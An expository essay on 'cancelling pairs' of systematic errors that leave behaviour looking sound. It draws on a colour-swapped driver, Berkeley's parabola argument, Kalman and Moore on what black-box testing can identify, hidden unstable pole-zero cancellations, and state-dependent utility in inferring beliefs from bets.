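# Undetectable Systematic Error: When Distortions in Perception and Response Cancel

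## What it means for two errors to cancel

An undetectable systematic error is a lasting flaw that never shows in a system's behaviour. It can arise when a system misperceives its situation and also responds wrongly to what it perceives, and the two errors offset each other so that it behaves as a sound system would. Mathematicians met a version of this problem in the eighteenth century, when they argued over why calculus gave correct answers. The problem has since come up in engineering and in research on human perception and language models, and philosophers disagree about whether an error of this kind is a flaw at all.

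Suppose a driver sees red things as green and green things as red, and has also learned the rule of the road backwards, to stop at green and go at red. Suppose too that the traffic light is a single lamp that changes colour, so that its position gives no clue. The driver sees a red light as green and stops, and sees a green light as red and goes. An examiner in the passenger seat would see no mistakes.

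| Driver | At a red light | At a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Sound eyes, right rule | sees red, stops | sees green, goes |
| Swapped colours, right rule | sees green, goes | sees red, stops |
| Sound eyes, backwards rule | sees red, goes | sees green, stops |
| Swapped colours, backwards rule | sees green, stops | sees red, goes |

Either flaw alone makes the driver a menace. Together they make a driver who passes the test.

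We can split the driver into two stages. The *perception stage* turns the state of the world (the colour of the lamp) into an internal state (how the lamp looks). The *response stage* turns that internal state into behaviour. A *distortion* is a systematic departure from what a stage should do, and two distortions form a *cancelling pair* when together they leave behaviour as it would be without either. The boundary between the stages is clear enough in the driver, but it can be much harder to identify in other systems.

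Cancellation is *exact* if it holds on every possible input, and *partial* if it holds only for some inputs, for some uses or on average. Suppose the driver learned the backwards rule only for traffic lights. At the market, ripe tomatoes look green and unripe ones look red, so the driver picks unripe ones. Braking and choosing tomatoes are two *consumers* of the same internal state, the look of a colour. A consumer is any process in the system that uses that state, and speech, memory and learning can be consumers too. A distortion in the response stage that makes up for the swapped colours in one consumer doesn't make up for them in the others.

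The examiner in the passenger seat is running a *behavioural test* (or black-box test), which means supplying inputs and observing outputs without examining the system's internals. *White-box inspection* means examining a system's internal states or parameters, or intervening on them. A surgeon who restored the driver's colour vision would be intervening in this sense, but the driver would still have the backwards rule, with no error in vision to cancel it.

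### Systematic and random error

The errors in a cancelling pair are systematic rather than random, which partly explains why such pairs are hard to find. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 20 grams heavy, and repeated readings of the same bag also scatter by about 5 grams. The 20 grams is systematic error, and the scatter is random error. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the typical size of the random error by a factor of √n but leaves the systematic error unchanged. After a hundred weighings of a 500-gram bag, the scatter of the average is half a gram, and the average is very close to 520 grams.

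Repeating a measurement exposes random error because the readings vary. A constant bias shifts all hundred readings by the same amount, and a careless user may mistake their consistency for accuracy. Finding the bias requires something from outside the series, such as a reference weight or a second scale.

If the cook's recipe is also misprinted and calls for 520 grams of flour instead of the correct 500, the cook pours until the scale shows 520 and gets 500 grams, give or take the scale's wobble. The loaf comes out well, so even an outside check of it finds nothing wrong. A reference weight would still reveal the scale's bias, but only because it tests the scale separately from the recipe.

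The driver is in the same position. A driver with random lapses, who misreads one light in fifty, will eventually run a red light in front of the examiner. The driver whose two errors cancel stops at all of a hundred red lights, and even after the hundredth the examiner cannot distinguish this driver from a sound one. Independent random errors in the two stages could not produce this result. They sometimes offset each other, but they accumulate overall, because the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Reliable cancellation requires distortions that stay constant or at least change together.

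### Neighbouring cases

Several familiar arrangements also give good behaviour in spite of a flaw, and it is easy to confuse them with a cancelling pair.

Redundancy is different from cancellation. An aircraft with two hydraulic systems keeps flying when one fails because the other still works, so at least one route from input to output is sound. The driver has no such route, since every decision passes through both the swapped colours and the backwards rule. Repair also distinguishes the two cases, because fixing the failed hydraulic system restores the spare without changing how the aircraft flies, while fixing only one of two exactly cancelling errors makes behaviour worse.

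Active correction works differently again. Some computer memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, chosen so that a single flipped bit leaves the block inconsistent. The hardware works out which bit has flipped and flips it back. What matters is that the repair depends on the error: a flip somewhere else gets a repair somewhere else, and where there is no flip there is no repair. The driver's backwards rule does not depend on the swapped colours in this way. If the eyes recovered overnight, the rule would still be backwards in the morning. (Learning blurs the line. Somebody who is still adjusting to distorting spectacles, missing the cup and aiming again, is actively correcting. Once the adjustment has hardened into a habit that no longer responds to misses, the spectacles and the habit are a cancelling pair.)

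Cancellation is different from luck. Suppose a driver sees red as green and green as red, but follows the correct rule. At a red light, the driver sees green, tries to drive on, and stalls the engine at the line. The car stops where it should, but it won't at the next red light. If the driver's rule were also swapped, the second error would always reverse the first, and the driver would respond correctly to either colour. This makes cancelling errors much harder to catch than luck, which fails when the situation is repeated.

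Deliberate concealment is perhaps the easiest to confuse with cancelling errors, since it also produces a clean record under examination. For example, engine software can detect an emissions test and reduce the exhaust gases only while the test lasts. An inspector can catch this by measuring the car unannounced on the open road. The driver with the cancelling pair behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and need not know of anything to hide. To that driver, stopping at what looks green may seem to be simply what one does at traffic lights.

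### Berkeley's parabola

George Berkeley, philosopher and bishop of Cloyne in Ireland, gave the classic early statement of the idea in a 1734 pamphlet. The calculus of Newton and Leibniz had been a great success, but its proofs relied on infinitely small quantities, which mathematicians treated as nonzero when they needed to divide by them and as zero when they wanted to eliminate them. Freethinkers were meanwhile holding up the calculus as a model of pure reason that made religion look poor by comparison. Boman (2017), in *Ghosts of Departed Errors*, describes Berkeley's pamphlet as an attempt to judge them by their own standards.

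In *The Analyst*, Berkeley accepted the theorems of calculus but disputed the reasoning used to reach them. He argued that a true conclusion does not prove that the premises were true or the inference sound, a point that applies well beyond mathematics. He then had to explain why reasoning he considered bad kept producing correct answers. His explanation was that mathematicians reach the truth "by virtue of a twofold mistake", and he worked an example to show it.

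In the parabola y² = px, the constant p sets how wide the curve opens. To draw the tangent at a point B = (x, y), it is enough to find the length T of the *subtangent*, the part of the x-axis between the point directly below B and the point where the tangent crosses the axis.

Move a little way dx along the axis, and the curve rises by dy. The method treats this bit of curve as a straight line lying along the tangent. The small triangle with sides dx and dy then has the same shape as the large one with sides T and y, so that

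T = y·dx / dy.

But the parabola bends away below its tangent. Over the distance dx the tangent rises by more than the curve does, by dy + z, where z is the gap that has opened between them. The correct formula is

T = y·dx / (dy + z).

Leaving out z makes the divisor too small and T too large. Call this the geometrical error.

To get rid of dx and dy, the method next applies the rule of differences to y² = px. The rule gives 2y·dy = p·dx, and hence dy = p·dx/2y. Working it out in full gives something else. The new point also lies on the curve, so (y + dy)² = p(x + dx), and taking away y² = px leaves 2y·dy + dy² = p·dx. Therefore

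dy = p·dx/2y − dy²/2y.

The rule drops the last term, which makes its value for dy too large by dy²/2y. This algebraic error makes the divisor too large and T too small, so the two errors have opposite effects on T.

It remains to show that they are the same size, and for this Berkeley went back to the Greek geometer Apollonius, who had proved without any calculus that the subtangent of a parabola is 2x. By similar triangles, then, the tangent rises over the distance dx by y·dx/2x. Since x = y²/p, this is p·dx/2y, and by the full equation above p·dx/2y equals dy + dy²/2y. But the rise of the tangent was dy + z. So

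z = dy²/2y.

The geometrical error removes z from the divisor, and the algebraic error adds exactly z back. The result is T = y·dx / (p·dx/2y) = 2y²/p = 2x, the value Apollonius gave.

For example, let p = 4 and let B be the point x = 1, y = 2, so that the true subtangent is 2. A large step, dx = 1.25, brings the curve to height 3, so dy = 1 and z = 0.25. With the geometrical error alone, T = 2 × 1.25 / 1 = 2.5. With the algebraic error alone, T = 2 × 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.25), or about 1.67. With both errors, T = 2 × 1.25 / 1.25 = 2. The errors cancel even though the step is far from infinitely small, and Berkeley insisted that they would cancel just as well with increments a foot or a yard long. The mathematicians had justified discarding certain quantities because they were small, but the cancellation did not depend on their smallness.

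Berkeley had no proof that errors compensate in every application of the calculus, as his modern editor, Douglas Jesseph, points out. According to Boman, the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness showed in 1969 that Berkeley's approach extends to every real analytic function, meaning every function that a power series represents around each point. The rule of differences gives the rise of the tangent, while Berkeley reads dy as the rise of the curve. The errors cancel because the same gap between tangent and curve therefore enters the calculation twice, once as a shortfall and once as a surplus.

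The mathematicians could also defend the calculation by defining dy from the start as the rise of the tangent, as modern textbooks do. Both formulas would then be correct, with no errors to cancel. Whether the calculation contains two errors or none therefore depends on what dy should stand for, and we can't determine that from the correct final answer.

Berkeley's next example is weaker. For the curve y = x², he began with a line that cuts the curve at two points a distance v apart along the axis, and found x²/(2x + v) for the length corresponding to the subtangent. Discarding v gives x/2, which is correct, yet discarding v seems to be the only error. Berkeley replied that treating the cutting line as a tangent was a second error. Jesseph objects that Berkeley assumes the equality he needs here. A critic who is sure of one error and sees a correct answer will be tempted to posit a second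 error that cancels the first. The earlier parabola example is stronger because Berkeley measured both errors there.

Lazare Carnot, a French engineer and statesman, later turned the charge into a defence. His *Réflexions* of 1797 grew out of an entry for a Berlin Academy prize, according to MacTutor's *Reflections on the metaphysical principles of the Infinitesimal Calculus*. In a passage that Shores (2008) reproduces in *Carnot in the History of the Calculus*, Carnot called the compensation of errors the true principle of the method. He regarded infinitesimals as auxiliary quantities that the calculator introduces for convenience and must eliminate for the result to be valid.

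Berkeley could inspect the proof line by line, as in white-box inspection, and he could measure each error against the true tangent, which he had from Apollonius. The driver's examiner has neither advantage. Can anyone detect a cancelling pair without them? If not, does the pair matter, given that the car stops at every red light? And is the driver malfunctioning? Engineers distinguish a fault (the cause) from an error (the deviant internal state) and a failure (the visible lapse in service), and they would find a fault and an error in this driver but never a failure.

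## When cancellation is exact and no test of behaviour can reveal it

The driver passes the test because the backwards rule exactly undoes the colour swap. The same cancellation can be built into almost any system with a perception stage and a response stage, and a short formula shows why.

Let s be the state of the world, e the perception stage and r the response stage. A sound system forms an internal state e(s), and its behaviour a is the response to that state:

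a = r(e(s)).

Now take any reversible operation φ on internal states, together with the inverse operation φ⁻¹ that undoes it. Let the perception stage apply φ to everything it produces, and let the response stage apply φ⁻¹ before doing anything else. In symbols, φ∘e ("e, then φ") takes the place of e, and r∘φ⁻¹ ("φ⁻¹, then r") takes the place of r. The behaviour becomes

a = r(φ⁻¹(φ(e(s)))) = r(e(s)),

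which is what it was before, for every s. In the driver's case φ swaps red and green. Swapping twice restores the original colours, so φ⁻¹ is the same swap, and r∘φ⁻¹ is the backwards rule.

When the distortions cancel exactly, a behavioural test gets the same answers from the distorted system as from an undistorted one. This is true even if the examiner chooses each input based on the answers so far, because those answers are the same for both systems and so lead to the same next input. However long the test runs, the two transcripts are identical, and any verdict based on the transcript alone must be the same for both systems.

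Ten internal states can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, and each shuffle, paired with a response stage that compensates for it, gives a system with the same behaviour. If the internal state is a quantity that can take any value, there are infinitely many such pairs.

### Gain and offset

Suppose a car's distance sensor reports 2x + 1 when the car in front is x metres away. Engineers call the 2 a gain error and the 1 an offset error. A response stage that halves the reading and subtracts 0.5 cancels both. At 10 metres the reading is 21, half of that is 10.5, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 10.

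The response stage has to correct both the scale and the offset of the sensor's reading, 2x + 1. If it halves the reading but subtracts nothing, it works with x + 0.5 and puts the other car half a metre too far away at every distance. If it subtracts 1 but doesn't halve, it works with 2x, and the error grows with distance. Halving and then subtracting 1 is also wrong, because halving has already reduced the offset to 0.5. In general, dividing a reading of gx + b by g and then subtracting b/g recovers x.

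A mismatched pair of stages can still pass a test at one distance. A response stage that subtracts 11 gets the right answer at 10 metres, since 21 − 11 = 10, but at 20 metres it gets 41 − 11 = 30. A tester who knew that both stages were straight-line functions would need to test only two distances, because straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Without that knowledge, the tester could check two hundred distances and still miss a mismatch somewhere between them.

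The correction need not be a separate step. If a sound car brakes when the distance falls below 5 metres, the distorted car can match it by braking when its reading falls below 11. An engineer reading the software would find the number 11 in the braking rule, but nothing to show that it compensates for a distorted reading.

### What exactness requires

The formula assumed that φ was reversible. That is slightly more than exact cancellation needs. What matters is that φ loses no information that the response depends on. A driver who saw red and green as the same grey could not follow any rule that separated them, backwards or otherwise. But a driver who saw red and amber as the same colour would lose nothing if the rule was to stop at both. So φ may merge two internal states as long as the sound response to both is the same:

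if φ(e(s₁)) = φ(e(s₂)), then r(e(s₁)) = r(e(s₂)).

A compensating response exists if and only if each distorted state goes with a single correct behaviour. Random noise usually breaks this condition. If a reading of 21 sometimes means 10 metres and sometimes 11, and the correct behaviour depends on the exact distance, no fixed response to that reading will be right both times.

The match also has to hold over the whole range of inputs. Suppose the distance sensor can't show more than 101, so it reads 101 at 50 metres and at every greater distance. Halving the reading and subtracting 0.5 gives the correct distance up to 50 metres, but gives 50 for anything farther away. Tests within 50 metres can't distinguish this sensor and correction from an exactly matched pair, and if greater distances never occur, the two pairs always behave identically.

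As the tomato example showed, every other process that uses the internal state has to match too. A system with several response stages r₁, r₂ and so on needs φ⁻¹ in every stage that φ would otherwise disturb. An examiner can expose a driver who has compensated only at traffic lights by asking, "What colour is that light?" If the light is red, the driver sees green, so an honest driver brakes but says "green". To pass this test, the driver must also invert the colour names, so that seeing green prompts the word "red". The examiner can then try another task, such as sorting coloured cards.

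However, a question can help the examiner only if its answer depends on something that φ changes. A driver with no compensation at all will still correctly say whether two lights have the same colour, because a reversible φ keeps different states different. The distance sensor's distortion, 2x + 1, doubles the gap between two cars but preserves which one is farther away. The examiner can therefore expose the sensor by asking how much farther one car is than the other, but not by asking which is farther.

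If a system has twenty consumers of the sensor's reading, one correction immediately after the sensor could serve them all. Every consumer would then receive the true distance, and we could reasonably count the sensor and its correction together as a sound perception stage. If each consumer instead has its own correction, φ no longer affects anything the system does, and it becomes disputable whether φ distorts the distance or only relabels it.

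### Systems that carry their state forward

So far the internal state has depended only on the present input. In most systems it also depends on the previous state, so the next state is an easily overlooked consumer of the present one.

Linear systems theory, a branch of mathematics that engineers use to design controllers, has an exact account of this case. It describes a system by the equations

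ẋ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx.

Here x is the internal state, a list of numbers, and ẋ is its rate of change. The input is u and the output is y. The matrices A, B and C are tables of coefficients. A determines how the state changes on its own, B determines how the input changes the state, and C determines how the output depends on the state.

Now let T be any invertible matrix, and describe the state by z = Tx instead of x. Substituting x = T⁻¹z into the equations gives

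ż = (TAT⁻¹)z + (TB)u and y = (CT⁻¹)z.

The triple (A, B, C) has become (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹). TB is the perception stage with φ added, and CT⁻¹ is the response stage with φ⁻¹ added. The extra term TAT⁻¹ converts the state back, lets it develop as before and converts it again. A system built to the new triple and started in the corresponding state gives the same output as the old one for every possible input. (The same algebra applies inside neural networks.)

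Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked the reverse question of which system produced a given record of behaviour. An experimenter records how a system at rest responds to a short, sharp pulse at each of its inputs. If the system is linear, this record also determines its response from rest to every other input, but many different systems could have produced the same record.

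Kalman's answer was that the record identifies only the part of the system that is both *controllable*, meaning the inputs can steer it, and *observable*, meaning it affects the outputs. The record identifies even that part only up to a change of coordinates, which for systems with constant coefficients is a fixed matrix T like the one above. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, states the result as engineering students now learn it: a system's input-output description determines its minimal version, the one with the fewest state variables, up to such a T.

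The experimenter therefore still does not know T, or anything in the system that is uncontrollable or unobservable. Not knowing a fixed T is usually harmless, but not knowing about the uncontrollable or unobservable parts can be dangerous.

### Moore's experiments on machines

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had reached similar conclusions about a different class of systems in 1956, in a paper called "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and each state produces an output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but can't look inside the machine. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a method for learning such machines from their behaviour. It treats two machines as equivalent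 if they turn every sequence of inputs into the same sequence of outputs, though their internal states may be quite different.

One of Moore's theorems concerns machines in which the inputs can lead from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can tell apart from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, "up to isomorphism", or renaming of the states. Experiments can establish how many states the behaviour requires and which inputs lead from one to another, but not which physical condition of the device corresponds to which state, or whether the device has spare states that duplicate others. In a finite machine, φ renames the states. Kalman quoted Moore's theorem beside his own and remarked that both concern the same abstract facts.

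Moore also found that testing a machine can destroy information about the state it started in. For example, a box might have two buttons, A and B, a lamp that is off, and three possible internal states. In state 1 the lamp comes on if the first press is A, in state 2 it comes on if the first press is B, and in state 3 it never comes on. A wrong first press puts the box into state 3 permanently. If the experimenter presses A and nothing happens, the box must have started in state 2 or state 3, but it is now in state 3 either way, and no further pressing will show which it was. With two identical boxes in the same starting state, the experimenter could identify that state by pressing A on one and B on the other.

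In another theorem, Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a longer experiment would tell apart from it. To prove this, one can take any record of inputs and outputs and design a larger machine that reproduces the record and then does something else. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) presents this as a basic limit on observers of black boxes and concludes that the next output may always be a complete surprise.

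That conclusion depends on the machine having no size limit. Suppose a box has one button and a lamp that is off. If the box might contain a counter of any size, a million presses without light prove nothing about the next press. But if the box has at most ten internal states, nine presses without light prove that the lamp will never come on. By then the box has either passed through all ten states or returned to an earlier one, and since the button is the only input, further presses can only lead to states in which the lamp was off.

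More generally, Moore showed that if two machines with at most n states each behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs will reveal the difference. An experimenter who knows n and can restart the machine can therefore determine its behaviour completely in a finite number of trials. With two buttons and at most ten states, this takes 2¹⁹ sequences of nineteen presses, a little over half a million. With at most twenty states, it takes about 550 billion sequences. The experimenter also has to learn n from outside the experiment, perhaps from the amount of memory in the device.

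Knowing a bound on the number of internal states protects against unexpected behaviour that appears only late in testing. It doesn't help detect an exactly cancelling pair of distortions, because renaming the states leaves their number unchanged. Even if the examiner knew exactly how many internal states the driver has and tried every sequence of lights, the examiner still wouldn't know how red looks to the driver.

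### A hidden instability

Kalman's result allows a system to have parts that do not affect its output. Such a part can grow without limit while the output looks perfect.

Engineers describe a linear stage by a *transfer function*, a fraction in a variable they also call s, which is unrelated to the state of the world. A value of s that makes the denominator zero is a *pole*, and one that makes the numerator zero is a *zero*. A stage with a pole at p has a natural motion proportional to eᵖᵗ, which dies away if p is negative and grows without limit if p is positive. Engineers combine stages in series by multiplying their transfer functions.

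Suppose the perception stage has the transfer function 1/(s − 1), with a pole at 1, and is followed by a filter, (s − 1)/(s + 1). The factor s − 1 cancels, so the product is 1/(s + 1). Judging by the product alone, the system appears stable and should settle after any disturbance.

Start both stages at rest and supply a constant input of 1. The perception stage obeys ẋ = x + 1, so its state grows in proportion to itself: x = eᵗ − 1. With time in seconds, x has reached about 22,000 by t = 10. The filter handles this by keeping a running quantity w, which obeys ẇ = 2x − w, and subtracting it from x. Solving for w gives eᵗ − 2 + e⁻ᵗ, and so the output is

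y = x − w = 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

which climbs smoothly to 1 and stays there. At t = 10 the filter is subtracting 22,024.47 from 22,025.47.

The growth never reaches the output y = x − w because the output's rate of change depends only on y and the input u: ẏ = ẋ − ẇ = (x + u) − (2x − w) = −y + u. In general, each zero of a stage blocks one particular input signal, and a stable stage with a zero at 1 blocks the growing signal eᵗ (Hoagg and Bernstein, 2007). Gilbert (1963) pointed out that unobservable motions of this kind can't be determined from the available outputs. If x were also measured, the problem would show up in seconds.

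Now suppose the filter is very slightly off, with its zero at 1.01 instead of 1. The output becomes

y = 1.01 − 0.005eᵗ − 1.005e⁻ᵗ,

and a small part of the explosion leaks through.

| Time (s) | Internal state x | Output, zero at 1 | Output, zero at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 147 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 1.00 | −109 |

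For the first second or two, a tester would have trouble telling the filters apart, but by t = 10 the slightly wrong one has driven the output to about −109.

Building a more accurate filter delays the failure only slightly. If the zero is at 1 + ε, the leak is (ε/2)eᵗ, which reaches a size of 1 at t = ln(2/ε). That is 5.3 seconds for an error of one in a hundred and 14.5 seconds for an error of one in a million. Each tenfold improvement in the match adds 2.3 seconds. In a control tutorial from the University of Alberta, students place a zero so close to an unstable pole that the plot shows no gap between them, and the response still blows up, only later. Braman explains in *Does pole zero cancellation happen and is it useful?* (2008) that the cancellation would have to be exact to work, and engineers almost never know exactly where a real system's poles are.

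Even a perfect filter does not make the arrangement safe. Kalman considered an analog computer, which represents quantities by voltages, running a simulation that contained an unstable, unobservable part. Noise in the circuits starts that part growing, but the user notices nothing as long as the circuits stay exactly linear. Eventually the voltages exceed the linear range and the computer stops working. In the example above, suppose the perception stage can't go beyond 1,000. It reaches that limit after 6.9 seconds, when the output is still almost exactly 1 and has given no warning. From then on x is stuck while w keeps rising towards 2,000, and one second later the output has fallen to about −630.

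Kalman complained that designers were relying on such cancellations deliberately. Some elementary design methods of the time added a zero to cancel an unwanted pole. He objected that this only disconnected the unwanted motion from the output and did not bring it under control. In his example, a system with three state variables has a transfer function that reduces to 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)) once a factor of s − 2 has cancelled. The reduced function describes a stable system with two state variables, but the real system has a third motion that grows as e²ᵗ.

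The order of the stages affects what a tester can see. With the filter first and the unstable stage after it, the product is still 1/(s + 1), but the filter now removes the part of the input that would have made the unstable state grow. From rest, nothing inside grows. But if a bump shifts the unstable state by a thousandth, the output includes that thousandth multiplied by eᵗ, and ten seconds later the output is about 23 instead of 1. Columbia University's lecture slides, *BIBO Stability*, give a similar example, in which the input can't reach the growing motion but the output would show it. MIT's lecture notes state the general rule that the output from rest depends only on what is both controllable and observable, while the output from an arbitrary starting state depends on everything observable. So a tester who can both jolt the system and feed it inputs has a chance of finding the instability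 when the filter comes first. When the filter comes second, a jolt to x shows briefly in the output and dies away, but keeps growing inside the system.

Unlike a fixed change of coordinates, this is a real hazard. The matrix TAT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A, so its natural motions grow or die away at the same rates. If x stays within limits, so does Tx. An awkward T might multiply every internal quantity by a million and overload the hardware, but an engineer can calculate the largest value in advance and allow for it. The unstable example has two state variables, although its behaviour requires only one, and the extra one has its own motion, which can outgrow any allowance. The University of Illinois' *Pole-Zero Cancellations and Stability* teaches students to judge a system's internal stability by the eigenvalues of A, because the transfer function can't show whether the hidden motions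 are harmless.

Changes of coordinates are safe only if they stay within bounds. The stable system ẋ = −x + u with output y = x can be described by z = Tx, where the conversion factor T = e²ᵗ grows with time. If the response stage multiplies z by e⁻²ᵗ, the cancellation is exact and the behaviour is unchanged. But a device that stored z would hold a value of about 485 million after ten seconds of constant input u = 1. Kalman's condition rules this out by requiring both T and its inverse to stay within fixed limits for all time.

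## False beliefs matched by mistaken aims

We can also divide an agent into its beliefs and its desires. The agent forms beliefs about what is likely based on the state of the world, and its desires determine what it chooses given those beliefs. If its beliefs are false and its desires are mistaken in a way that exactly offsets the error, it makes the same choices as a well-informed agent with sensible desires.

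Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world s, and let u(s, x) be the utility of an outcome x in that state, a number for how much the agent values it there. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act f with the largest value of

Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s and the sum runs over all states. Beliefs and desires enter the sum only as a product. So give the agent some other beliefs p′, and change its utilities to

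u′(s, x) = u(s, x) · p(s)/p′(s).

Now p′ cancels in every term, so the agent ranks all acts as before. The false beliefs act as φ from the previous section, and the altered desires act as φ⁻¹. The cancellation fails only if p′ gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability under p, because that state's term is then zero whatever its weight.

### The umbrella

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.2, carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1 in any weather, and getting wet lowers it by 10. A sound agent expects to lose 1 with the umbrella and 0.2 × 10 = 2 without it, so it takes the umbrella.

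Another agent believes that rain has probability 0.6. The ratio p/p′ is 1/3 for rain and 2 for dry weather. Suppose this agent cares a third as much as it should about anything that happens in the rain, and twice as much as it should about anything that happens in dry weather.

| | Sound agent | Agent with both distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella | 1 in rain, 1 in the dry | 0.33 in rain, 2 in the dry |
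| Cost of leaving it at home | 10 in rain, 0 in the dry | 3.33 in rain, 0 in the dry |
| Expected cost of carrying it | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of leaving it | 2 | 2 |

An agent with only the false belief would expect a loss of 6 from leaving the umbrella at home. It would still take the umbrella, so this choice alone wouldn't reveal the false belief. But if carrying the umbrella meant a loss of 3, this agent would take it, while the sound agent and the agent with both distortions would leave it behind.

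The match also holds after a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of the days when it will rain and on 20 per cent of the days when it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the forecast in that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. After a prediction of rain, the sound agent's belief in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and its expected costs are 1 with the umbrella and 5 without. The other agent's belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, and its expected costs are 0.57 with the umbrella and 2.86 without.

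Each of those figures is 4/7 of the sound agent's, because the final division is by a total of 0.56 rather than the sound agent's 0.32. Since this factor is the same for every act, it can't change which act is cheapest. Both agents leave the umbrella at home after a prediction of dry weather, and both would pay up to 0.28 for the forecast.

The errors cancel only under limited conditions. If the agent also misjudged the forecaster's reliability, its weights would generally have to change from one forecast to the next to keep the errors cancelling. And if it came to believe from years of weather records that rain has probability 0.2, but kept the same weights, it would expect a loss of 1.67 with the umbrella and 0.67 without, and would leave the umbrella at home.

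### Reading beliefs from bets

Economists and statisticians have long tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If the second agent can win a small prize by betting either on rain or on dry weather, the rain bet is worth 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 of the prize to it, and the dry bet 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. It therefore bets like someone who thinks rain has probability 0.2. An observer who assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent in any weather will wrongly conclude that its belief about rain is correct.

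The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents them. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that this uniqueness depends on assuming that utility is the same in every state, which the axioms don't establish. Economists call utility that varies with the state of the world *state-dependent*.

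Baccelli illustrates the problem with a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in private correspondence. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks the chances are even. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he bets as though survival were twice as likely as death. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets as though she were certain to survive. In both cases his bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer cannot tell from them that the inferred probability is wrong.

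Other changes in what Smith wants do show up in his choices. Suppose his wife's death would make him more cautious, so that a prize of x dollars has utility x if she lives and √x if she dies. With 100 dollars at stake, he would rather bet on her survival. With 25 cents at stake, he would rather bet on her death, because the prize has utility 0.5 if she dies and only 0.25 if she lives. If money had the same utility in both states, no single belief would explain both choices. A change in utility stays hidden only if, within each state, it multiplies every utility by the same factor, adds a constant to every utility, or does both. The weights in the umbrella case only multiply utilities in this way, so they stay hidden.

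### Questions, prizes and acts

The simplest way to separate an agent's beliefs from its desires is to ask it what it believes. If the umbrella agent is honest, it says that rain has probability 0.6, because the weights that correct for its false belief when it acts don't change what it reports.

Paying for accuracy can undermine this test. A *scoring rule* pays people according to how well their stated probabilities fit what happens, with payments set so that people earn the most, on average, by stating what they believe. But the umbrella agent discounts payments that arrive in the rain and doubles the value of those that arrive in dry weather. To maximize the payments' value to itself, it should state 0.2. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility is a serious difficulty for such rules.

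An observer could also learn the agent's belief from bets on a prize that the agent values equally in every state. If the odd weights apply to umbrellas and wet clothes but not to chocolate, the agent will prefer chocolate if it rains to chocolate if it doesn't, because it thinks rain is more likely than not. If the weights apply to chocolate too, its bets will again fit a belief that the chance of rain is 0.2. The observer therefore has to know something about the agent's desires to infer its beliefs from its bets.

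*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed using preferences under hypothetical probabilities instead. An observer can ask the umbrella agent whether, if rain were as likely as not, it would accept a loss of 1 in dry weather to avoid a loss of 3 in the rain. The sound agent would accept, but the other agent, for which these losses count as 2 and 1, would refuse. An observer who learns the weights this way can divide them out of the agent's bets and recover its probability of rain, 0.6.

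*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does. Baccelli raises the more basic difficulty that nobody can choose between acting on one set of beliefs and acting on another, so an observer has to take the person's word for some of these preferences. He argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way.

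Acts that change the probabilities themselves can reveal the umbrella agent's errors without anyone questioning it. Suppose it has no umbrella but can pay 0.5 for a route on which the probability of rain is 0.1 lower. The sound agent's expected loss falls from 2 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it pays. The umbrella agent thinks the new route lowers the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5. It weights losses by 1/3 in the rain and by 2 in the dry, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 10.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.25 on the new route and 0.6 × 10 × 1/3 = 2 on the old one. It therefore keeps to the old route.

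After a forecast, the agent compares acts that all share one set of probabilities, so a common factor drops out. Here each act has its own probabilities, so to match the sound agent on both routes, the other agent would have to assign rain three times its true probability and dry weather half its true probability. The two assigned probabilities add up to 1 only when the true chance of rain is 0.2.

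The economist Jacques Drèze first used such acts to identify beliefs in his 1958 doctoral thesis. In a 2018 paper he described a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores, who might meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that brings down the mast. The sailor's bets on these outcomes reveal only the products of probability and utility. Taking on a crew would make losing the mast less likely in a storm, so the sailor's choices about a crew show how he weighs losing the mast against minor damage, but not how he weighs a storm against no storm. To find that, Drèze uses tomorrow's forecast and assumes that the sailor accepts the weather office's figures for how often each forecast occurs.

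The umbrella agent shows why that assumption matters. Its beliefs imply that the forecaster predicts rain on 56 per cent of days, but the true figure is 32 per cent. If it accepted the true figure and the forecaster's record, it would have to lower its belief in rain to 0.2, and its beliefs would no longer match its mistaken aims. The same point applies to *Bayesian Identification* (2019), which derives beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how a person's choices vary under two sources of information, one more informative than the other. Since the umbrella agent and the sound agent choose alike after every forecast, a method that uses only those choices must give the same answer for both.

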